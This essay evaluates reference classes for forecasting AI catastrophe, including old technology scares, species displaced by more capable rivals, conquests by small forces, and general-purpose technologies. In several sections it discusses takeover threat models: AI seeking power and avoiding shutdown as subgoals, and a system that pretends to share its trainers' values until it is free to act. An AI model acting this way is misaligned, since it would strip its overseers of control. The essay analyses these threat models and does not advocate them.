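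According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen also said that every era has its hysteria, citing the Salem witch trials, the rise of Nazism and the Communist revolution in Russia. He presumably meant that crowds can become irrational. But people who warned in the early 1930s that the Nazis would bring disaster were right, so a list of hysterias that includes Nazism is no evidence that fears prove unfounded.

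Orben gives a more careful account of how these scares develop, as a cycle with four stages. People become worried about a new technology, often because they assume it will change society whatever anyone does. Politicians gain credit for taking the worry seriously and leave the answer to scientists. The scientists lack a theory that carries over from one technology to the next, so they start from scratch. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has the public's attention. She notes that parents who would once have feared radio drama might now welcome it if it got their children off their phones.

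*Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the technology think tank ITIF, introduced past technology scares as the work of generations of fear mongers. But Orben writes that the evidence did not calm the public in any of her cases, and that society moved on to worrying about something else. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* similarly reports that complaints tend to target whatever is new, and that hardly anyone now complains about printing. People can stop worrying because a danger was imaginary or because they have got used to it, so the end of a scare does not show that the prediction failed.

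Orben's cases are also nearly all about media and the young. They give good reason to doubt the next alarm about what an app does to teenagers, but very little information about extinction. She also discusses David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harmful effects are plain, people have built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. This counts against the optimist too, because waiting to see whether a fear fades can make a real harm harder to control, though Orben thinks that restricting technologies as a precaution can go too far. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* is similarly cautious in applying the idea of panic cycles to AI. It covers ethical worries such as privacy, and claims only that it would not be unprecedented if some of them faded.

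Deciding which predictions to count is no easier when they succeed. taw wrote that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union, apart from the "background noise" of people who predict such things every year. A commenter, MatthewB, replied that everyone he had known in the intelligence community in the late 1980s gave the Soviet Union less than five years, or ten at most. When Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this, MatthewB made enquiries and found many stories of water-cooler talk but only two people who had made a firm prediction, one of them more or less after the fact. So taw was nearly right about the written record, but only by excluding some predictions as noise, and another reader asked what objective source taw had used to decide which ones to exclude.

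A fair rule for deciding which cases belong in a reference class is one that a forecaster could apply on the day of the warning. A commenter called Larks came close to giving one. When coal seemed to be running out in the 1890s, or food in the 1960s, a forecaster who looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have expected growth to continue at 2 to 3% a year, and would have been right. That rule does not depend on whether people panicked or on the outcome. Yudkowsky suspected Larks of picking convenient cases, and asked what the same approach would have predicted about nuclear weapons, the moon landing or the Internet.

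### Warnings that were right, and warnings that worked

The second step of the optimist's argument, that the predictions failed, looks different once the list includes warnings that nobody finds amusing.

| Warning | What people did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol will poison the public (1925) | Went on selling it for decades | It poisoned the public |
| CFCs, gases used in fridges and spray cans, will damage the ozone layer (1974) | Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production | The ozone layer thinned and is now recovering |
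| The date bug will disable computers (1990s) | Spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs | Few serious failures |
| Nuclear war will end civilisation (from 1945) | Built up arsenals, but also signed treaties and set up hotlines | No nuclear war so far |

Leaded petrol is the clearest counterexample. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned in 1925 that the poisoning would be so gradual that nearly everybody would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He was right, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. An optimist could reasonably distinguish Henderson, a scientist with a legitimate concern, from people who panic. But the same distinction applies to AI, where some of the people giving the warning helped invent the technology, as Andreessen acknowledges. He suggests that they exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important. That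 may be true of some of them, but it is an argument about these particular people, so it belongs to the inside view.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland correctly warned about the danger of CFCs. People believed them, and governments acted before the worst could happen. A warning that helps prevent a disaster looks like a false alarm to anyone who checks only whether the disaster happened.

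The Y2K bug is harder to judge because it is hard to tell how many failures the repairs prevented. Italy and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain but also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But they also relied less on old custom-built systems and used software that American companies had already repaired. AI optimists and pessimists can therefore both cite the small number of failures as support for their views.

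Predictions of nuclear disaster should not count as failed yet, because the weapons still exist and the danger has no end date. But President Kennedy did attach a date to a related warning in 1963, when he spoke of the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Governments signed a treaty against their spread in 1968, partly out of the same fear, though some countries might have held back without it.

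A forecaster who ignores self-defeating warnings will mix up two questions: whether the disaster will happen, and whether it would happen if nobody did anything. Suppose nine past warnings all ended without disaster, but two were correct and people averted the harm. The formula for small records then gives 5% for the first question (zero in nine) and 25% for the second (two in nine). An optimist who wants people to ignore the AI warning needs the second probability, but a list of disasters that did not happen can only be used to estimate the first.

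Pessimists can abuse this point, because anyone whose prediction failed can claim to have prevented the disaster. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famine on that scale did not happen, and the plant breeders who raised harvests in Asia had started work years before his book. A forecaster who calls a warning self-defeating should be able to name who acted on it and what they changed.

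### Counting feared inventions

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to quantify this kind of argument in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of reference classes for advanced AI. He selected inventions from a Wikipedia timeline for which he could construct a story about how they might cause something like extinction, then applied the formula for a record with no occurrences. Unlike taw's and Andreessen's classes, his contains technologies rather than warnings, because he used his own judgement of what an observer could reasonably have feared and did not check whether anyone had feared it.

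He counted in three ways. The table gives his estimates for the fifty years after an invention, with the number of cases each one implies.

| What he counted | Cases implied | Chance of extinction | Rate that would make the clean record a 1-in-100 fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions, first definition | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Threatening inventions, second definition | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

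In the second row he grouped inventions into categories, so that successive versions of a device are not counted separately. In the third he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to work out how many past inventions would have struck him as dangerous. The highest and lowest estimates therefore both come from counting single inventions, and the tenfold gap between them comes from two ways of deciding which inventions were threatening.

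If each category of threatening invention had a 40% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving nine of them. Surviving all nine therefore makes a risk above 40% per category very hard to believe. It is much weaker evidence against a 10% risk, because humanity would survive nine such categories 39% of the time. A long list of harmless inventions can provide stronger evidence, but only if each invention is an independent test of the risk.

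He thought the estimates were too high for a reference class forecast, because the formula starts from even odds and leaves out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years humans have already survived. The estimates also cover only extinction, not a permanent loss of control.

Another of his classes gives much lower numbers. It contains extinction threats whose estimates have some empirical basis, including asteroids, exploding stars, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. The highest figure over fifty years is 0.056%, which comes from extending the statistical pattern of past biological attacks, a power law, to eight billion deaths. Even the lowest estimate for threatening inventions is about 11 times as large.

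Most of that gap reflects how much people know. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. If a forecaster knows only that an invention seems threatening, the estimate depends mainly on the starting distribution. The two methods give very different estimates for nuclear war. A report by Pamlin and Armstrong, which Freitas-Groff uses, puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ends civilisation, or ends human life, at 0.00005% a year, or about 0.0025% over fifty years. A forecaster who treated nuclear weapons as just another category of threatening invention would estimate 5%, or 2,000 times as much.

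The better class for AI depends on how AI differs from an asteroid. Freitas-Groff expected the figures for known threats to be too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is difficult and a system that pursues goals might do it deliberately. He acknowledged that the figures could also be too high, since the threats in that class have passed some empirical scrutiny and the AI threat has not.

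### Extinctions leave no one to count them

Pessimists sometimes object that the historical record could not include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed a version of this point for natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. They argued that estimates based on observed frequencies will understate the risk from hazards that destroy observers.

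In their simplest model, a catastrophe either happened at some past time, with probability *P*, or did not. If it happened, observers would still exist today with probability *Q*. The chance that observers who exist today will find the catastrophe in their past is then

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, this comes to about 9%, so a catastrophe that had an even chance of happening appears in the history of only one in eleven surviving worlds. If *Q* is zero, it appears in none of them, however likely it was.

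The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), agreed that people could not discover such a catastrophe in their own past, but denied that this biases their estimates the way survivorship bias does. A made-up example shows why someone might agree with him. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two views, that every feared invention has a 50% chance of killing everyone and that every one has a 1% chance. If humanity then survives ten of them, the forecaster should favour the safer view by more than 900 to 1, because survival had about a 90% chance on that view and about a one-in-a-thousand chance on the other. These probabilities are the same even though nobody could have observed extinction. In a well-known story by the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner who survives a volley from a large firing squad likewise has good reason to think that the marksmen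 meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. This is hardest to settle for the distant past, when an asteroid might have prevented humans from ever evolving. But the prisoner was already alive before the shots, and the people who lived through the first atomic tests were already alive before the tests. Freitas-Groff similarly noted that recent, human-made threats have had little time to produce this kind of selection. The survivorship objection is therefore weaker against a list of modern inventions than against a record of asteroid impacts. It also does not explain why so few disasters have killed a tenth of humanity, since the survivors could have recorded them.

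### A rule that is nearly always right

Even an accurate record can be a poor guide to action. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a security guard in a building that burglars hardly ever visit. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but his employer hired him for the other 0.1% and could now replace him with a rock that has "it's just the wind" written on it.

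The optimist's rule of dismissing fears about technology can be right most of the time and still miss serious dangers. Someone who had answered every such fear since 1800 with "it will be fine" would usually have been right, but would have said the same about leaded petrol. Counting the correct answers doesn't measure how much harm followed from the wrong ones. Whether precautions are worthwhile depends on what they would sacrifice and how much harm they might prevent, and people who accept the same base rate can disagree about both. Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation, thinks that precautions would sacrifice a great deal.

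None of this shows that the AI warning is correct. Alexander accepts that a guard who blames every noise on the wind is usually right. He also worries that such rules create false agreement. If ten guards all say a noise is the wind, their employer may become ten times as confident, although none of them checked. An optimist who is reassured by how many sensible people dismiss the AI warning should find out how many of them have studied AI and how many are relying on the same list of old scares.

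## Species and societies displaced by more capable rivals

The pessimist answered the optimist's list of old scares with the Neanderthals. The argument behind that answer has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a much more capable kind of agent appears, the less capable ones lose control of their fate.
2. Advanced AI would be such an agent.
3. So humans would probably lose control of theirs.

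The cases here are encounters, not warnings, so a good record of them would show how often the harm itself occurs.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. In *Human Compatible*, the book from which he drew the article, he asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas are stronger than people but their survival depends on what people do about forests and hunting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, asked why neither chimpanzees nor Neanderthals ever switched humanity off. He answered that people foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would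 be much better at this.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out what he called the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world, he wrote, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better at those tasks and don't want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo addresses the condition about obeying separately in the conclusion, where he argues that AIs will pursue long-term, large-scale goals, and that by default those goals will conflict with what people want. The history of gorillas supports neither claim, because it bears on what happens once a more capable agent with its own goals exists, not on whether AI developers will produce one.

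Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, looks for cases where the less capable party stayed in charge. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said the only model we have of this is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Futurism, *Mommy Issues*). He therefore wants developers to build AI that cares for people as a mother cares for a child (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the argument in an interview with Zhao (2025) that December and on Canadian radio in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

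"Only" is too strong if it covers small differences in intelligence, because clever people take orders from less clever employers every day. Hinton presumably means a large gap. But a baby doesn't control its mother the way people hope to control AI. She decides what it eats and where it sleeps, and it does well because she cares about it. Under a similar arrangement with AI, humans would no longer be in charge of their future, so Hinton's good outcome might count as an existential catastrophe.

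### What the counts show

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the argument. He looked up the share of other species that died out after humans arrived somewhere. He then averaged that share over all the great apes or all the primates, because they are also intelligent and, as far as he knew, have driven no species extinct. He also included mammals that people introduced to islands, because they bring abilities that the local animals have never encountered.

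| What died out | Humans alone | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genera of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Species of megafauna | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Each mammal predator that people introduced raised an island bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points. Introduced plant-eaters made no difference.

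Freitas-Groff's estimates for extinction in the fifty years after a more capable agent appears run from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69%, and their weighted geometric mean, which tiny figures pull down much further, is 0.524%. The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, so a fifty-year estimate required an assumption about how fast AI would change the world. At the pace of a biological species, AI would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. If what matters is how much computation it performs, it could get through the equivalent of human prehistory in that time. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to each possibility.

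The large percentages in the table measure how much was lost in each case, not how often the arrival of a more capable rival leads to disaster. The loss of half the megafauna shows how bad one arrival was. It doesn't show that half of all newly intelligent species cause mass extinctions, just as an air crash that kills half the passengers doesn't show that half of all flights crash. The damage humans did is also uncertain, since scientists still disagree about how many of the extinctions the changing climate caused. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them than the Americas or Australia. An optimist could take this as a reason to introduce AI gradually.

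### Why extinction and loss of control differ

A species can lose control of its fate long before it goes extinct. The decline of mountain gorillas depended on human decisions, and so did their recovery. There are now a little over 1,000, more than in the 1980s, because people decided to protect them.

Freitas-Groff measured control by the share of resources that the newcomer takes. Humans use about half of the world's land, or 15% of its surface, while humans and their livestock make up about 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all biomass. His fifty-year estimates run from practically zero to 50%, with an arithmetic mean of 5.99% and a geometric mean of 0.0141%. The arithmetic mean is close to the one for extinction. Across all his reference classes, however, the average for AI control of resources is between 16% and 26%, compared with 0.03% to 4% for extinction. Most of that gap comes from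 his figures for organisations, automation and past inventions. He places the risk of existential catastrophe between the two ranges.

However, share of resources is a poor measure of lost control. Elephants still have a good deal of land, but people could wipe them out if enough of them tried. By that test, nearly every large wild mammal has lost control of its fate, so the base rate is close to 100%. This is the highest figure the pessimist's comparison gives, but loss of control is also the hardest outcome to define. Elephants never planned their future or governed anything, so they had less control to lose than humans have.

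### One arrival, or 450

Only one species has ever reached human-level intelligence. If the reference class is newly intelligent species, humans are the only member, and they caused mass extinctions, so the formula for small records gives a 75% chance that the next one will too. If the class is the eight species of great ape, one case in eight gives 17%, and if it is the roughly 450 species of primate, the estimate is 0.3%. As with the lists of feared inventions, the estimates differ only because of what is counted.

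Sceptics have good reasons for wanting the wider class. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that elephants have not defeated gnats and don't rule them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, similarly notes in a passage quoted by Freitas-Groff that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. So a lead in intelligence does not always bring control. A pessimist can reply that what matters is the kind of lead humans have, which lets them build on one another's knowledge and change almost any environment. That is plausible, but it narrows the class to a single member, which is too few for a reliable base rate.

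Neanderthals would be a second member of this reference class if they were less capable than *Homo sapiens*. Their brains were about as large, and archaeologists disagree about how their abilities compared. Someone who concludes that they were less capable because they died out is using the outcome to decide what belongs in the class, as Andreessen did when he defined a moral panic as irrational.

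Optimists can also point to animals that thrive beside humans. Rats live on human waste and are hard to get rid of, people keep dogs for company, and more than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people eat them and their eggs. These animals are numerous for different reasons, and the chickens have no control over their lives, so anyone who offers them as a comforting precedent should say which of them humans would resemble.

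### Conquests by small forces

In some encounters in human history, both sides could plan and negotiate. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

| Commander | His own force | What he took | What helped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, 1,000 at the end | The Aztec empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 native allies; smallpox |
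| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | The larger Inca empire | Civil war, plague, local allies, seizing the emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, to 1513 | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Strategic ports | Better ships and armour; local allies |

He concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region even if its technology is only somewhat better, it knows little about the place, and its own leaders are fighting one another, as when Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He doubted that technology alone explained the results, because he doubted that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. He guessed that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. For AI, he suggested imagining a war between people who take advice from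 AI and people who don't, in which the AI advisers end up in charge of the winning side.

To the objection that he had chosen only convenient cases, Kokotajlo replied that three such successes from one small region in one period could hardly be chance. He had not heard of Afonso when he began writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from about the same time, and then found one. That is better than picking all three from memory, but he was looking for another success. He also wrote that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts, but some failures are easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and four survived. Afonso failed to capture Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513. A base rate for small conquering forces would have to include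 such expeditions.

Readers objected that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo answered that it played no part in Afonso's success. He added that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, and that it struck Cortés's allies too. Even if he is right, these were contests between humans, so they can't show what superior intelligence does. They are better evidence against the idea that a newcomer must be stronger than everyone else combined to take over. They also show how much the newcomers relied on local people, who made up nearly all of the army that took the Aztec capital. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies.

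### States and companies

Humans built some of the more capable agents. Freitas-Groff treats states and companies as more intelligent than any one person because they combine many minds. Using measures such as government spending as a share of national income, he estimates that organisations control between 4.7% and 50% of resources, with a weighted average of 20%. So organisations have become very powerful without wiping out the people who created them.

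Grace uses companies to test the general argument for AI risk. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and together their staff can do things that no individual can. If those features were enough for catastrophe, companies should already have caused one. She accepts that companies cause real problems, but most people think other organisations can keep those problems under control.

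The usual reply is that companies are made of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime. Grace correctly answers that the argument about AI then needs to include this difference. The pessimist's reference class should contain only agents that can act without the cooperation of the less capable party. Companies don't belong in it, and neither does an AI system that needs people to run its power stations. Much of the disagreement is then about how long AI will need people.

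People have not always kept companies under control either. The East India Company, a British trading firm, won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757 and went on to rule much of India. It lost power only after a large rebellion, when the British state took over its territories in 1858. Its shareholders would have put it in a different reference class from the one chosen by the people it ruled.

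### Objections to the comparison

The optimist in the opening exchange said that Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose. Freitas-Groff says this difference is one reason his species figures may be too high, although on balance he leans towards thinking they are too low. Russell replies that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, or foresee all the harm a very capable system would do in pursuing a wrong one.

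Grace thinks this underestimates learning from examples. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but a program trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever does. AI systems might learn human values about as well. She makes an exception for a system that pretends to have the values its trainers want until it is free to act. Such a system's real goals could be almost anything. The animal record provides no useful evidence here, because in the nearest precedent, the breeding of wolves into dogs, the breeders were more capable than the animals.

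Another objection is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The psychologist Steven Pinker says stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun says machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell quotes both and answers that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. Hinton likewise expects capable AI agents to adopt survival and control as subgoals.

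The extinctions give Russell some support. People hunted mammoths for meat and didn't need any wish to rule over them. But his reply shows only that a machine would have some reason to seek power. Grace notes that ruling the universe would help her find romance, but she has never seriously considered it because it would take an absurd amount of effort. Whether a takeover would be worth the effort to an AI system depends on how easy it would be, and nobody knows that.

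Her deeper objection is to the first premise. She doubts that humans dominate other species because individual humans are clever. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person in a rich country today can order drinks from across the world. The difference comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that other people have built up. If that is right, an AI system as clever as one person, working alone, would have little power. AI systems' power would also depend on whether people let them own property, vote or hold positions of authority.

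This is a strong objection to simple versions of the argument, but Ngo's version already attributes human control to coordination and technology. Grace also guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another, so they may be in a stronger position than a comparison of individual minds suggests. Her objection still applies mainly to speed and scale. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding one brilliant person did not make it quick. A few AI systems somewhat cleverer than any person would not outdo a whole society, though a very large number of them might. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no way to think it overwhelmingly likely.

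### Analogy or reference class?

An analogy applies what we understand about one case to another because the same causes seem to be at work in both. Using a reference class means counting outcomes across cases chosen without regard to how they turned out, with enough separate cases for the count to be informative.

The island birds come closest to a reference class. People have introduced predators to many islands, and biologists can count the bird species that survived and the ones that died out. But the class would fail Yudkowsky's similarity condition, because AI differs from rats and cats far more than rats and cats differ from each other. The arrival of humans is a better match, but it gives only one independent case. Humans reached Australia, the Americas and New Zealand at different times, but they were the same species each time. The conquests are more numerous, but nobody has counted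 the failures alongside the successes.

The gorilla problem is an analogy, and the percentages that people attach to it depend mostly on whether they divide by 1, by 8 or by 450. It is still useful because humans show that one kind of agent can take control of the future of nearly all the others without setting out to do so. Anyone who believes that this could not happen to people needs to explain, using facts about AI, what would prevent it. Carlsmith uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk, and he calls it an intuition pump whose logic is "very far from airtight".

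## Electricity, steam power and other general-purpose technologies

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread through most of the economy and change how it works. The essay criticizes both utopians and doomsayers for picturing AI as something like a separate species. Comparing AI with conquistadors, or with the species that outlasted the Neanderthals, treats it as a rival, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a mistake.

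Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to have major effects. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI would change mental work as earlier technologies changed mechanical work, but over decades, not months or years. He and Kapoor expect people and institutions to stay in control without drastic new policies or scientific breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They had argued in 2024 that no reference class is good enough to yield a probability of AI catastrophe, so they use history to understand how such changes happen, not to derive a base rate.

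### Why the effects take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into stages that run at different speeds. Scientists invent a method, companies turn it into products, some people start using the products, and then whole organisations rearrange their work. The middle two columns of the table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, and the last column gives the equivalent steps for factory electricity.

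| Stage | Example in AI | How people measure it | Factory electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | The dynamo and the electric motor |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Motors built to drive machinery |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | One big motor in place of the steam engine |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Factories with a new layout |

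A benchmark score is evidence about the first row only. The economic effects wait for the last.

The best-known account of factory electrification is a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison opened his New York generating station in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s. *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, by the design consultancy IDEO, puts the gap between Edison's first station and a visible effect on productivity at nearly forty years.

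The delay had a physical cause. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners who tried electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which brought little advantage, according to the publisher O'Reilly's account of a talk about the essay. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so factories could arrange them in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings. But that required new buildings, and an owner whose steam plant still ran had little reason to scrap it. By analogy, a company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval is like a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts and belts.

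There is simple arithmetic behind this. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the time a project needs and does that part instantly. If the rest takes as long as before, the project goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. When AI does half the work, the project takes half the time. When it does 80%, the project goes five times as fast, however brilliant the AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier waves of technology have often already sped up the tasks that AI does well, so that what remains is slow for other reasons, such as regulation. Their example of an institution that resists improvement is air traffic control, which still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

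Electrification is only one case, however, and people remember it partly because the lag was so long. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good choice because it helped economists understand why information technology took so long to raise productivity. But he wants to give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and to the productivity gains from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended early. Someone who had learned only from electricity would have expected the information technology boom to last longer.

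### Other lessons from the same history

The class also supports a low estimate of catastrophe. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies in a 2005 book, beginning with the domestication of plants. None has caused an existential catastrophe, so the formula for a record with no occurrences gives the next one a 0.5/25, or 2%, chance of causing one.

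Humanity as a whole has kept control of its future through past general-purpose technologies, but some groups have lost control of theirs. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across much of the world, and industrial weapons and transport helped European states conquer most of Africa in a few decades. Whether these cases belong in the reference class depends on whether the forecaster thinks advanced AI would be a tool that all of humanity holds or a power that some hold over others.

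The Industrial Revolution fits awkwardly among the precedents that optimists use to predict gradual change. IMF (2025), an article in the fund's magazine, describes it as the first wave of technology to transform the economic system, and advises readers to distrust extreme predictions because railways and computers raised equally large hopes and fears. However, The Economist's *The AI boom* points out that the sustained growth that came with steam, and the acceleration that came with electricity, were unprecedented. A forecaster in 1750 who relied on the growth of earlier centuries would have missed both. Hanson counts the Industrial Revolution in his growth modes as the transition from farming to industry, so the same event appears in his argument for explosive growth and in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for gradual change.

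Horses fared worse than people did. Steam power at first increased the demand for them, because railways carried more goods and horses hauled those goods to and from the stations. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the rest of their work. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that human workers might go the same way. The comparison has an obvious weakness, since people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote on policies about them. But the history of horses shows that technology can raise the demand for a kind of labour for a century and then remove it within fifty years, so a long period of reassuring employment figures doesn't rule out the same outcome for human workers.

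Depending on how he counts inventions, Freitas-Groff estimates that 1.25% to 17.8% of major inventions prove transformative, which doesn't necessarily mean catastrophic. These estimates are for an invention that nobody knows much about yet. Someone who accepts the comparison with electricity has already placed AI among the inventions that transformed society, so they can't use the low figure as a reason to expect little change.

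### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, a group led by Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon surpass people at almost everything. The group answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander helped write. They expect AI to enter a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and they think calculations about what AI cannot do will then be out of date.

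They also dispute the history of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The AI Futures Project replies that these are the most cautious users, and that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive ones. While hospitals deliberated over official prediction tools, doctors started asking ChatGPT questions. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

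On this account, the most important adopters are the AI companies. They are skilled users, face little regulation, and can immediately use each new model to help develop the next. This work would not slow down even if hospitals took thirty years to change. If it produces a system far more capable than people, that system could help remove obstacles to adoption elsewhere, for example by influencing regulators.

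Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI research itself also has limits, because AI has to learn from the real world. A program could master chess by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took two decades because it wasn't safe to let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and it sees no reason why future AI could not learn from as little experience. A reader who largely agreed with the group still thought that its examples of people surpassing earlier limits, as in athletics, showed gains that get smaller each time, and that to support a runaway process it would need to show that AI improvement works differently.

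The AI Futures Project's other example comes from the economist Tyler Cowen, who on 3 March 2020 divided people thinking about COVID-19 into "growthers", who extended the curve of cases, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes were rare. The growthers were right. The group admits that this is one success and that it could have picked a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. The example is also weaker evidence against base rates than it seems, because Cowen's base-raters were relying on what they had seen themselves. Influenza pandemics had spread around the world in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, so a forecaster who asked how often a new respiratory virus with sustained spread goes global would have been worried.

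Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They decline to respond point by point because they think the two sides are talking past each other. In their view, the limits on AI's power lie mostly outside the AI, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Self-improvement therefore matters little to their forecast, while the other group's forecast depends almost entirely on it. They say this is why a middle ground is so hard to find. Because the two positions assume different causes, combining parts of each may produce a forecast that contradicts itself.

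Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the two accounts don't blend well. A forecaster can still give each a probability but shouldn't average them into a moderately fast future that neither side expects. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong, and they concede in a footnote that this becomes more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

They distinguish access to AI from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below 76%, but the questions differ, and clinical decisions cover more than diagnosis, so each side can cite an accurate figure.

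### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025 both groups signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had met at a workshop that July to look for strong disagreements about the near future, but found none.

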